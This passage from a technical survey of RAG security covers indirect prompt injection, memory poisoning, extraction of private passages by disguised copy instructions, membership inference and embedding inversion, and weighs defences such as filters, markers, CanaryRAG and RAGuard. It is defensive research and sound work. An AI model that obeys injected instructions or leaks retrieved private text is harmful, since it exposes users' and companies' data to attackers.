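In these attacks the model could do more than write text for an employee to read. An attacker can steal data from a system that has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The pump company's assistant already has the first two, because it reads internal files and supplier websites. It has the third if it also displays images from the web or sends email. Removing any one of the three would block this kind of theft, but a hidden instruction could still make an assistant with purchasing rights order the wrong pump.

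Tools can also let an attacker change plans during an attack. In EchoLeak, the attacker had to decide what to ask for before sending the email. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack by the security company Rubrik that removed this limit. When a user asked Copilot about a malicious document, the document opened a two-way channel to the attacker, who could then send prompts, read Copilot's responses and choose what to ask next.

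Products from companies other than Microsoft are also affected. The security company PromptArmor extracted data from Rovo, Atlassian's AI agent, without the user clicking on anything. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows customer tickets and internal documents in the attacker's logs, which the attack obtained by bypassing an organisation-wide control on web searches.

Researchers created all of these cases. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for indirect injection, but the existence of these tools doesn't show how often the attacks succeed.

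### When the assistant remembers

Many assistants save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. In memory poisoning, an attacker uses a document to get a sentence into those notes, where it can influence conversations unrelated to that document.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains text hidden from human visitors. The hidden text names an agency as the official provider for emergency bookings and recommends it for all urgent changes. The software that extracts the page's text doesn't distinguish visible from hidden text, and the assistant saves the claim as a useful fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the agency.

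By then the note may contain no instructions and read like an ordinary fact, so a filter that looks for commands would have little to detect. The note's source is also lost unless the software recorded which page it came from.

In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that the effect of prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a poisoned memory may take effect weeks later. The difference is smaller in a retrieval system, because a hostile document can take effect again whenever the retriever returns it. Deleting the document removes the threat from the index, but doesn't remove a note that the assistant has already saved.

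The best-known academic attack on an assistant's memory is MINJA, presented at NeurIPS in 2025. The attacker uses the assistant like any other user and asks a series of questions that lead it to save a harmful record. TechRadar reports that more than 95% of attempts planted a record and more than 70% achieved the attacker's aim, across GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The rates may be lower in real systems because MINJA was tested under idealised conditions, as a January 2026 paper on health-record assistants pointed out.

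Memory poisoning has also worked on a commercial product. In August 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, an attack on Microsoft Copilot that used memory poisoning as one step (TechRadar, *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*). The attack began with a malicious link rather than a retrieved document.

Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, whether the user has confirmed it, and a risk score. The score rises if the memory contains phrases meant to set future behaviour, or a company or web address the assistant hasn't seen before. Memories about payments or security contacts receive extra weight whatever their source. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the software holds the new one until the user decides.

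These checks would also interrupt honest users. Someone who tells an assistant to use metric units from now on is also trying to set its future behaviour, and a company that changes its travel agency creates a real contradiction. The scoring makes poisoning harder, but once a false memory gets through, the assistant relies on it as much as any other.

### Scanning passages for instructions

An operator can run a classifier on each retrieved passage and remove those that seem to contain instructions for the model. EchoLeak evaded this kind of defence. Ravia attributes this to a shortage of good training examples, since hostile instructions can cover any subject in any language or tone. The classifier also has to distinguish hostile instructions from the many legitimate ones in office email.

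When attacks are rare, even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can remove far more harmless passages than malicious ones. Suppose staff ask 1,000 questions a day, each question retrieves ten passages, and only one of those 10,000 passages is malicious. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would remove about 100 harmless passages to catch the malicious one.

The delay is easier to keep low. A classifier processes each passage once and produces a score, much as a reranker does. The reranker in the *RAGMark* tests took 24 milliseconds for ten passages, so a classifier of similar size should add about 4% to that system's 560-millisecond response time. The operator could also scan passages before indexing them, which adds no delay to a query, but would then have to rescan the corpus after each improvement to the classifier. Rescanning the 9.2 million Wikipedia passages at the same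 speed would take about six hours.

Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, tested a milder approach that moves suspicious passages down the ranking instead of deleting them. Their system labels network traffic as harmless or as one of nine types of attack, using records of similar past traffic. Part of the defence scores each record for signs of injection:

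s(injection) = 0.5 × m + 0.5 × c

Here m is 1 if the text matches any of a list of suspicious patterns and 0 otherwise, and c is the text's highest cosine similarity to a set of known injections. The system adds this score to two other suspicion scores, one for records that barely resemble the query and one for records whose label doesn't fit their content. It then subtracts 0.3 times the total from the record's retrieval score.

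A record that matches a pattern and has a similarity of 0.8 to a known injection would score 0.9 and lose 0.27. If an attacker reworded it to avoid the patterns and lower the similarity to 0.3, it would score 0.15 and lose 0.045. The defence therefore depends on new attacks resembling old ones, and the EchoLeak researchers wrote their email to avoid that resemblance.

In the experiments, a hidden instruction changed the system's label in 35–55% of cases when its record was the only one retrieved, and in 0.6–2.4% when the system retrieved several. Apurba and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of records. The other records probably still supported the right label. They report a negligible loss of performance on clean data, but this doesn't show how many harmless records the filter ranked lower.

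Those low rates are encouraging for systems that choose among a few labels, but they don't carry over well to Copilot. Legitimate records can outweigh an instruction to change a label, but a mailbox contains nothing to counter an instruction to add an image to an answer. Even with a success rate of 0.6–2.4% per retrieval, an attacker would have a 45–91% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 retrievals if each were an independent attempt. The tested system was also weak to begin with. Its average F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.68 on the same test traffic for a conventional classifier that used no language model.

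### Marking text and ranking its sources

Another defence is to leave the passages in the prompt and try to make the model treat them as data. The operator's software can put markers around each passage and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. If the same marker is always used, an attacker can easily write a false end marker, followed by text that appears to come from the operator. Choosing a new random marker for each query prevents this. The software can also alter the passage, such as by putting an unusual character between its words, so that the model can recognise untrusted text at any point.

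Marking needs no extra generator pass. Simple markers add a few tokens per passage, but inserting a character between every two words could nearly double the text's length in tokens. Doubling a 3,000-token context would add 0.6 cents per question at the GPT-6 Sol price and lengthen the wait for the first token. Altering the text heavily can also make it harder for a weaker model to understand.

Both methods still rely on the model following the operator's warning. Willison doubts that anyone can be confident such a warning will work every time, because a hostile instruction can be phrased in so many ways.

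Developers can strengthen the warning by training the model to rank its sources of instructions. They give the model examples in which instructions from the operator, the user and a retrieved document conflict, and reward answers that follow the higher-ranked source. The operator ranks above the user, and retrieved text has no authority of its own. This takes extra training but adds no delay to a query. Too much of this training can make the model less useful, since it may start ignoring a manual that the user has asked it to follow.

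EchoLeak's email would be a hard case for this training because it didn't openly contradict the operator or the user, and its instructions looked like office procedure. A model can learn to resist many such messages without having a fixed rule that blocks all of them. Attackers with access to a similar system can also keep rewording a message until it works.

### Limiting what an instruction can do

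The remaining defences restrict what the model can do when hostile instructions get through. An operator can block images and links to outside addresses, require an employee's approval before the assistant sends anything, or turn off its tools whenever outside text is in the prompt. Ordinary software enforces these rules, so persuasive wording can't change them.

A more elaborate design uses two models. The first reads the untrusted passages but has no tools, and it returns only a fixed kind of result, such as a date or a choice from a list. The second can use tools but never receives the passages. A hidden instruction could still make the first model return the wrong date, but it couldn't instruct the second model to send a file.

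The first model adds an extra generator pass. On the *RAGMark* hardware, reading ten passages and writing a short answer took about 526 milliseconds, so this design would nearly double the response time if both models were that size and handled prompts of similar length. With GPT-6 Sol, a second pass over the same context would raise the cost from 0.8 to 1.6 cents. The design also rules out some useful work. For example, if the first model can return only a date, the assistant can't draft a reply to the rest of the email.

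Asking for approval costs employees time, and an employee who has to approve dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests.

Copilot already had several limits of this kind, and the attacks bypassed them. The browser's approved list controlled only what the browser loaded, so it had no effect on requests from Microsoft's own servers. Tamilselvan recommends checking authorisation each time one component passes work to another, particularly where an assistant can read sensitive records, create documents and run code in the same task. For the pump company, that would mean checking the image loader, the file scanner and any other software that handles the assistant's output, since any of them might send data outside.

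## Extracting the document store through questions

An attacker who can query a RAG system may not need to plant instructions in a document to steal data, because the system sends its answers directly to them. They can try to make the generator copy out the passages it has retrieved, or use its answers to infer whether a particular document is in the corpus. Someone who steals the index's vectors can also try to turn them back into text without querying the system.

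### When nobody checks who is asking

Private text can leak without any attack. Suppose the pump company's indexing software reads the shared drive through an administrator's account, which can open the payroll folder, and the retriever searches the whole index for every employee. A warehouse worker who asks how pay rises work may then get an answer drawn from a colleague's salary letter. The fault is in the retrieval step, which doesn't check her access rights, and not in the generator.

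Deleted files can cause the same problem if their passages stay in the index. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which Copilot for Microsoft 365 revealed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

The remedy is to store with each passage a list of the people who may read it, and let the retriever search only the part of the corpus D that is open to user *u*:

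D(u) = { p ∈ D : u may read p }

If the software ranks the whole corpus and then removes the forbidden passages, a user may be left with one passage or none, even though permitted ones ranked just below the cut. If it checks permissions before ranking, honest users lose nothing they were entitled to read, and checking a list takes far less computation than running a model. But the index usually holds a copy of the permissions, so someone who loses access to a document may still be able to read it through the assistant until the copy is updated.

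Access checks can't stop users from copying text they are allowed to consult. For example, a company that sells answers from a medical database wants to let customers ask about anything in it without letting them copy the whole database.

### Making the generator copy its passages

To extract passages, the attacker asks a question on a likely subject and adds an instruction to copy out the supplied text. If the generator follows the instruction, its answer contains the passages retrieved for that question. The attacker then repeats the request with a question on another subject. The attack requires only a user account and a rough idea of what the corpus covers.

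*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six published attacks of this kind under the same conditions. The researchers treated each attack as a method for choosing questions plus a fixed copying instruction, so they could swap either part. Each attack had 200 queries. The four corpora ranged from 3,633 medical documents to 577,401 emails from the energy company Enron. They tested six language models on all four corpora and eight more on the medical one.

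They counted a passage as leaked if more than half of its words appeared in the answer in the same order. With N queries that each retrieve *k* passages, an attacker can get at most k × N different passages. The leakage rate is the share of this maximum that the attacker obtained, and it comes close to a simple product:

leakage ≈ coverage × trigger rate

Coverage is the number of different passages retrieved, divided by the maximum possible, k × N. The trigger rate is the share of queries for which the generator copied at least one passage. On the Enron emails, one attack's questions reached about 87% coverage with both Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen-3-235B. Gemini copied passages for 88.5% of the queries and Qwen for 0.5%, so the leakage rates were 72.3% and 0.5%.

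The table gives leakage rates for the Enron emails with three of the models.

| Attack | How it chooses questions | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirates of the RAG | explores keywords, guided by earlier answers | 88.3% | 83.2% | 6.8% |
| The Good and the Bad | asks questions prepared in advance | 72.3% | 69.5% | 0.1% |
| GEN-PIDE | asks about names and terms that a language model thinks likely | 69.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
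| RAG-Thief | continues from text already leaked | 44.4% | 3.3% | 64.4% |
| IKEA | asks harmless-looking questions, adapted to earlier answers | 23.2% | 15.4% | 1.0% |
| DGEA | searches for text whose vector will retrieve new passages | 11.2% | 16.5% | 8.1% |

As with the poisoning attacks, the ranking changes between models. IKEA's low rates are a slightly unfair measure of it, because its designers meant it to extract knowledge without a copying instruction, and the researchers added one to make the comparison possible.

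These percentages are shares of the maximum number of passages the attack could have retrieved, not of the corpus. The retriever returned five passages per query, so the maximum was about 1,000, and 88.3% of that is roughly 880 emails, or 0.15% of the Enron collection. A small corpus is much more exposed. The attack in Pirates of the RAG leaked 60.5% of the maximum from the medical documents with OpenAI's o4-mini, which is about a sixth of that corpus. In a longer run, the same attack reached 47% coverage after 1,000 queries and 84% after 6,000, where coverage appears to mean the share of the whole corpus.

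The attack is cheap. Against the small Qwen-3-8B model, Pirates of the RAG used about 300,000 input tokens and 11,500 output tokens for its 200 queries to the Enron system. It obtained about 700 emails, and the tokens would cost about 71 cents at GPT-6 Sol prices, not counting any fee for using the target. RAG-Thief obtained slightly fewer emails, but it used 580,000 output tokens and would cost about $6.65.

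Models that follow instructions better tended to leak more. The correlation between the trigger rate and a standard test of instruction-following was 0.58, which is moderate and based on only a handful of models, and OpenAI and Google have both released newer generations since. In the retrieval software, rewriting each query into several variants, which many systems do to improve results, helped even clumsy questions reach new passages. A reranker made almost no difference.

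A filter on incoming questions can block open requests to copy documents but miss disguised ones. When GPT-4.1 mini checked each query for signs of theft, leakage from the Pirates of the RAG attack on a financial corpus fell from 48.7% to 0.2%. Leakage rose to 52–58% when Zhang and colleagues disguised the copying instruction as a routine sorting or formatting task, because the filter recognised little more than words such as "repeat" and "verbatim". Adding a check that blocked answers too similar to the retrieved text lowered this to 21–27%.

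### Testing whether a document is in the corpus

In membership inference, the attacker has a document and wants to know whether the corpus contains it. Someone with a copy of a patient's referral letter could find out which clinic is treating that patient. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that when the document is present, the system's answers tend to be more accurate and agree more closely with it. The attacker measures this difference.

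Early attacks asked outright whether a sentence appeared in the context, or hid words in the document and asked the system to fill them in. Filters can recognise such requests. Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, describe an attack called MEntA that asks ordinary-sounding questions instead. A language model writes five questions that cover the beginning, middle and end of the document, and the attacker puts a short summary of the document in front of each to help the retriever find it. A second model then splits each answer into sentences and judges whether any of them follows from the document. The score for document *d* is

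score(d) = (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ − rᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of questions, sᵢ is 1 if answer *i* contains a sentence that the document supports, and rᵢ is 1 if it contains a refusal such as "I don't know". If four of five answers are supported and the fifth is a refusal, the score is (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. The attacker sets a threshold using documents whose status they know.

MEntA needs no access beyond a user account. The researchers tested it on three collections, each with 1,000 documents that were in the corpus and 1,000 that were not. With the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model as generator, its AUROC was 0.991 on scientific papers, 0.989 on medical ones and 0.893 on a COVID-19 collection. On the scientific papers, it identified 90.6% of the documents in the corpus while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. An older attack with natural questions, designed to ask 30, reached an AUROC of 0.915 when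 limited to five questions, the same limit as MEntA.

An attacker who tests many documents would still make many mistakes. If only one in 100 candidates is in the corpus, the attack would produce slightly more false identifications than true ones at those rates. It is more useful to someone who already has good reason to suspect that one particular document is in the corpus.

Filters did badly against MEntA. GPT-4 recognised only about 6% of its questions as attacks, and a detector for queries unusually close to one document flagged up to 88% of harmless queries.

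### Rebuilding text from stolen vectors

A thief who steals vectors can often recover the text behind them, though some operators treat vectors as harmless because they are only lists of numbers. Morris and colleagues demonstrated this recovery in 2023 with a method called vec2text. The thief first trains a model on pairs of texts and their vectors, then uses it to guess the text behind a stolen vector. They embed the guess with the same embedding model that the victim used. A correcting model compares the guess's vector with the stolen one and rewrites the guess. These steps repeat until the vectors stop getting closer. The thief must be able to query the embedding model, as anyone can with a commercial one, but doesn't need to see inside it.

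In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried vec2text on two commercial embedding models, using 800 short texts in each of five categories. Ignoring capitalisation, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's model. From the OpenAI model, they also recovered 24.5% of general prompts and 14.4% of Wikipedia texts. Training the two attack models for the OpenAI vectors took about 62 hours on five graphics cards.

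All of these texts were 60 to 80 characters long, roughly one sentence, whereas a passage in the *RAGMark* corpus averages 215 words. The health prompts also often followed stock patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, which may have made them easy to guess. They resemble users' questions more than stored documents, so the result may matter most for an operator who logs the vectors of past queries. A RAG system must store the text of its passages somewhere to put them in a prompt, and a thief who steals that text along with the vectors doesn't need to invert them.

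Newer methods need less access. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, do without training on pairs. A language model proposes possible next words, and the attacker embeds a few of the candidates with the victim's model and the rest with a model of their own. A mapping W, fitted as the attack proceeds, converts the attacker's vectors eᵢ into approximations of the victim's vectors vᵢ:

minimise over W: Σ ‖eᵢW − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

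The last term keeps W from fitting a few examples too closely. The software keeps the candidates that read naturally and whose converted vectors lie nearest the stolen one. With OpenAI's small model and web text, the reconstructions scored 25.6 out of 100 on a measure of words shared in the same order, compared with 13.7 for the next best method under the same limits. Reconstructions at that level reveal the subject and some of the wording but are far from exact copies.

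Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed the need to query the victim's model. Their method learns to translate vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one without matched pairs. In two tests, the translated vector was closest to its true counterpart for 95% and 99% of texts. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 81.3% accuracy on an open embedding model without querying it during the attack. This accuracy is probably per token, so it doesn't mean that four in five texts were recovered in full.

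The usual defence is to add random noise to stored vectors. This blurs the differences the retriever relies on, so honest users get worse search results. Kim and colleagues also report that standard noise defences didn't effectively stop their attack. Another proposal is to multiply every vector by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that this changes a vector's length but not its direction, so a thief can undo it by rescaling every vector to length 1. Elaasar and Lopes recommend guarding vectors as carefully as the text they came from, which has no downside for honest users.

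### Giving the generator less to copy

An operator can have another model condense each passage before it reaches the generator. In LeakDojo, this model copied only the phrases and numbers relevant to the question. With Google's Gemma-3-27B, leakage fell from 39.2% to 8.5% for the financial corpus and from 20.2% to 0.9% for the scientific one. But the answers became less faithful to the retrieved text. On the scientific corpus, their faithfulness score, assigned by another language model, fell from 86.4 to 41.4 out of 100. With two other models, leakage from the medical corpus rose slightly.

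A summary in new words hides more of the original, but it removes the exact wording, which honest users often need. An employee checking whether the P40's warranty excludes seawater damage has to see the clause as written. Condensing is also slow and expensive, because each passage requires a model call and the generator can't start until those calls finish.

RAGFort, a defence that Li and colleagues published in 2025, changes both the index and the generator. It retrains the vectors so that different subjects lie further apart, which makes it harder for an attacker to move from one subject to the next. It also pairs the generator with a reference model of similar or larger size and restricts how much fine detail the answer contains. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* that generating answers this way takes two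 to four times the usual computation and can nearly double the delay. The work of preparing the index also grows with the corpus. Users who need precise details are the most likely to notice the restriction on detail.

### Noise with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much any single document can affect what a system reveals. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of its use in RAG, gives the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two corpora that differ in one document, and let M be a system that includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

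Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Leaving δ aside, no output can be more than 2.7 times as likely with a document as without it at ε = 1, or about 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10. A membership test can have an AUROC of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 at ε = 1 and 0.99995 at ε = 10. Three of the five systems in the survey run their main tests near ε = 10. Zhang found no justification for this value in real deployments and attributes the choice to the methods becoming useful at about that level.

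One method splits the retrieved passages into groups, runs the generator on each group separately, and chooses the next token by a vote across the outputs, with noise added to the result. A detail that appears in only one passage gets only one vote, so the noise can hide it. This protects a patient's unusual diagnosis, but it also hides the P40's warranty period if only one page states it.

Another system writes one draft answer per passage, picks out the words that appear in many drafts, and writes the final answer from those words. With ten passages and 200-token drafts, a query would cost roughly 3 cents at GPT-6 Sol prices instead of 0.8 cents.

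A privacy budget stated for one answer doesn't cover a whole conversation. At ε = 10 per answer, the simplest bound for 100 answers is 1,000, and more careful accounting barely lowers it. The guarantee also usually applies to one document rather than one person, so the general bound for a patient with 20 records is 200 at ε = 10.

To limit the total privacy loss, some systems give each document its own privacy budget and stop using the document when its budget runs out. If a document can be used only once and one query in four needs it, it is more likely than not to be gone within three queries. Other systems use the whole budget in advance to generate a synthetic corpus, then answer every question from that corpus instead of the original. They can answer any number of questions, but they lose any detail that the synthetic corpus omits.

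An assistant that shows staff the original passage from a document can't offer differential privacy for that passage. The system can't display a document that isn't in the corpus, so the definition allows it to display one that is in the corpus with a probability of at most δ. At a typical δ of 0.0001, that is at most once in 10,000 answers.

Noise modelled on differential privacy may also protect less in practice than the term suggests. Nguyen and colleagues report that MEntA's AUROC stayed at around 0.90 with Phi-4 under several defences, including this kind of noise. By the formula above, keeping the AUROC for any one document at or below 0.90 would take a total ε of about 2.2 across all five questions.

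### Planting markers in the passages

Xie and colleagues propose detecting extraction instead of making it less productive. Their defence, CanaryRAG, inserts random strings at the start of sentences in the retrieved passages just before the passages enter the prompt. The strings have no meaning, so the generator almost never repeats them when answering a normal question, but it usually copies them when it copies a passage. CanaryRAG checks each stretch of the answer for these strings before releasing it, and stops the answer if it finds one.

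An attacker who knows about the markers can tell the generator to leave them out, or to write its answer in code. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second, hidden check at the same time. A small model receives one of the marked passages and the user's question, along with an instruction to reproduce the passage. Here the software expects to see the markers. If the user's message tells the model to suppress or scramble them, the small model tends to follow that instruction too, and the missing markers raise the alarm. With *m* markers in the passage, the rule is usually

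alarm if the answer contains any marker, or the hidden output contains fewer than m − 1

The hidden check raised the share of attacks that CanaryRAG caught from 51.8% to 94.1% when attackers tried to evade detection by suppressing the markers, and from 23.4% to 95.6% when they did so by disguising the output.

The researchers also ran two attacks, Pirates of the RAG and RAG-Thief, on three systems to measure how much of a 500-passage corpus an attacker could copy in up to 1,500 attempts. They let the attacker continue after every alarm. The table gives averages relative to an undefended system. It also gives answer quality on one medical system, measured by similarity to an expert's answer.

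| Defence | Passages recovered | Computation | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.517 |
| Reranker | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.518 |
| Summaries | 0.67 | 4.80 | 0.485 |
| RAGFort | 0.60 | 3.25 | 0.493 |
| CanaryRAG | 0.04 | 1.90 | 0.515 |

CanaryRAG adds less computation than summarising because it runs one check per query, while summarising needs a call for each passage. The check runs while the answer is being generated, and response times were close to those of the undefended system. It still nearly doubled the computation, because the checking model had seven billion parameters and the generators had three to eight billion. The relative increase would be smaller with a larger generator. All of these figures come from CanaryRAG's designers, who stood to benefit if the older defences performed poorly.

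CanaryRAG is meant to stop bulk copying. It doesn't address membership inference, and an attacker can still collect facts one at a time through ordinary questions.

False alarms occurred on 0.08–0.15% of harmless queries. An operator could reduce their effect by blocking a user only after several alarms. At the higher rate, a user who asks 100 harmless questions has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off three or more alarms, if the alarms are independent.

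They wouldn't be independent for someone whose work involves quoting. A contracts clerk who regularly asks for the exact text of a clause is making the same kind of request as an extraction attacker, and could be blocked within a morning. Xie and colleagues argue that legitimate quotations mostly come from public material, such as statutes, which needs no protection. This doesn't hold for the pump company, whose staff quote internal warranty terms and supplier contracts. The company could leave markers out of the documents that staff need to quote, but an attacker could then copy those documents without setting any off.

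## Judging each retrieved passage on its own

The simplest filters for retrieved text score one passage at a time, sometimes alongside the question. They look for signs that an attacker tried to make the passage rank highly, such as garbled words or a copy of the question, but don't check whether the passage is true.

### Surprising words

When an attacker swaps words in a passage to make it rank higher, the result often reads like gibberish. Perplexity filters look for this. A small language model, often the 2019 model GPT-2, reads the passage and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a passage of *n* tokens t₁ to tₙ,

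perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick from ten equally likely tokens.

Suppose the four tokens of a short phrase have probabilities of 1/10, 1/5, 1/20 and 1/2. Their product is 1/2,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 2,000, or about 6.7. If an attacker adds four junk tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each, the perplexity of all eight tokens rises to about 259. But if the same four tokens are in a 100-token passage that is otherwise as predictable as the phrase, the perplexity is only about 9.0. A legitimate passage on an unusual subject could easily have a higher perplexity than that.

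Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured how different attacks change the perplexity of text on Natural Questions. Clean text had a perplexity of 143. Word swaps aimed at two retrievers raised this to 989 and 5,726, which a filter would catch, but swaps aimed at a third gave only 113. Adding the question to the document gave 119, and text from a language model trained to write retrievable falsehoods scored 74. A filter that looks for high perplexity would therefore rate these fluent attacks as less suspicious than clean text.

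### RAGuard: comparing two halves

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, a filter that makes a short stretch of garbled text harder to hide. A benchmark of misleading documents and a defence that judges the generator's outputs are also called RAGuard, but they are unrelated to this filter.

RAGuard first retrieves three times as many passages as the generator needs, usually 15 instead of five. It splits each passage into two halves and calculates *f*, the logarithm of the perplexity, for each half. It then computes three scores:

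difference = f(first half) − f(second half)

maximum = the larger of f(first half) and f(second half)

similarity = s(question, passage)

If the four junk tokens are all in the first half of the 100-token passage, that half has a perplexity of 12.0 and the other 6.7, a difference of about 0.58 in *f*. The maximum is meant to catch passages with garbled text in both halves, where the difference could be small. The similarity score can catch fluent passages that are unusually close to the question, as they tend to be when the attacker has copied it. A legitimate FAQ page might also fail this test, because it too puts each question directly before an answer.

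RAGuard sets its thresholds from a random sample of 1,000 passages in the corpus. It removes a passage if its difference is in the top or bottom 2.5% of the sample's scores, or if its maximum or similarity is in the top 2.5%. Together these rules should remove at most 10% of legitimate passages. Removing them does limited harm because the generator receives the five highest-ranked passages left after the 15 are filtered.

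The similarity rule can't work exactly as Cheng and colleagues describe it. The top 15 passages out of 2.7 million are almost certain to be closer to the question than 97.5% of a random sample, so the rule would remove nearly all 15. But in the experiments, the similarity test alone removed only 4.7% of honest Natural Questions passages, so the threshold was probably set differently. When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt the filter, they set its thresholds using honest passages that the retriever had returned for other questions.

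Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard missed 4–8% of PoisonedRAG's passages across the three usual question sets and removed 3–10% of the clean ones. A filter based on the perplexity of whole passages missed 41–59% of the poisoned passages and removed 40–70% of the clean ones. RAGuard's false-positive rates are hard to interpret, though, because on Natural Questions it removed 2.8% of clean passages with all three tests but 40% without the maximum test. RAGuard removes a passage that fails any one test, so dropping a test can't cause more removals unless the thresholds also change.

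Kumar and Sahaym's version of RAGuard missed 19.1% of the PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions and removed 6.5% of the legitimate ones. One likely reason the miss rate is higher than Cheng and colleagues' is that they focused on attackers who know the retriever's parameters and whose word swaps leave garbled text, while Kumar and Sahaym used the form of the attack that copies the question.

### DRS: unusual directions

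DRS examines a passage's vector instead of its words. The vectors of honest passages vary widely in some directions and barely at all in others. DRS checks for passages whose vectors have shifted in the directions where honest passages barely vary.

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, describe a related detector that uses all the directions but gives more weight to those with little variation. Its score is

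score = Σⱼ (shift along direction j)² / (variance of honest passages along direction j)

If honest passages have a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another, a shift of 1 from the average honest vector adds 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 100 in the second. A plain distance measure would score both shifts equally. Xian and colleagues also blend each variance with the average variance, so that a poorly estimated variance close to zero doesn't dominate the score.

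They found that adding unrelated text to a question moves its vector almost at right angles to the original. The combined text stays similar to the question, so an attacker can attach almost any content to a question and still get it retrieved. Legitimate medical passages were much further from the questions, at an angle of about 70 degrees with one common retriever, so a passage that combines a question with an attacker's text lies in a region with few legitimate passages.

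The detector caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's passages at a threshold that 95% of known clean passages pass. But to set up the detector, the operator needs clean documents related to the questions they want to protect. These are easier to collect for a medical service with predictable questions than for an assistant that searches a whole shared drive.

DRS did much worse when Kumar and Sahaym tested several filters on the same retrieved passages. The table shows the miss rate and false-positive rate for three of them. Each corpus had about 21,000 to 34,000 documents and 40 test questions. The poisoned text for Natural Questions came from PoisonedRAG, and Kumar and Sahaym generated the rest from its template.

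| Corpus | Perplexity: missed / honest removed | RAGuard: missed / honest removed | DRS: missed / honest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100% / 0.5% | 19.1% / 6.5% | 85.4% / 15.4% |
| Medical | 6.2% / 0% | 0% / 11.5% | 70.0% / 3.5% |
| Financial | 100% / 0.5% | 14.6% / 10.4% | 83.3% / 9.4% |
| Legal | 55.1% / 0% | 7.8% / 10.8% | 81.6% / 12.8% |

The perplexity filter caught almost all the poisoned medical text but none of PoisonedRAG's original text, so a good result on generated examples is weak evidence that a filter will catch other attacks. RAGuard performed best of the three, but every poisoned passage in the test contained the target question, and RAGuard's miss rate rises steeply when the question is absent.

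DRS is also easy to set up badly. In an early version of their study, Kumar and Sahaym estimated the variances from 199 honest passages, fewer than the 384 dimensions of their vectors. With so few examples, some directions appeared to have no variation, so almost any new passage seemed suspicious. The filter removed 94.5% of honest medical passages. With enough examples, this fell to 3.5%.

### RAGPart and RAGMask: splitting and masking

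Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that change how the system ranks documents. Both rely on an attacker's document ranking highly because of a small part of its text.

RAGPart splits each document into *N* fragments and embeds each one separately. It then averages the vectors of every combination of *k* fragments, so five fragments taken three at a time give ten vectors per document. The system searches with each set of vectors and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. This can work because retrievers tend to give a fragment a vector similar to that of its whole document. Some retrievers learn to do this by training on random excerpts paired with their source.

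If two of the five fragments are hostile, nine of the ten three-fragment combinations contain at least one, but only three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a single hostile fragment loses its effect when averaged with two honest ones. Under that assumption, only three combinations favour the hostile document, and it loses the vote. With three hostile fragments, seven combinations contain at least two, and the defence fails.

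A short planted passage, such as one of PoisonedRAG's, may have no benign fragments. Confundo, the attack trained to work even after its text is split, would also be a hard case.

After an initial search, RAGMask hides a few tokens of a retrieved document at a time and measures how much the document's similarity to the question drops. If the drop reaches a set threshold, RAGMask discards those tokens. It then ranks the documents again by what remains.

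In the earlier toy example, the false warranty claim scored 0.80 with the question in front of it and 0.47 without it. If a mask covered the question and the permitted drop was 0.20, RAGMask would discard the question and rank the passage at 0.47, below both honest pages. RAGMask might also discard the one sentence in a long honest document that answers the question, because hiding that sentence could lower the similarity just as much.

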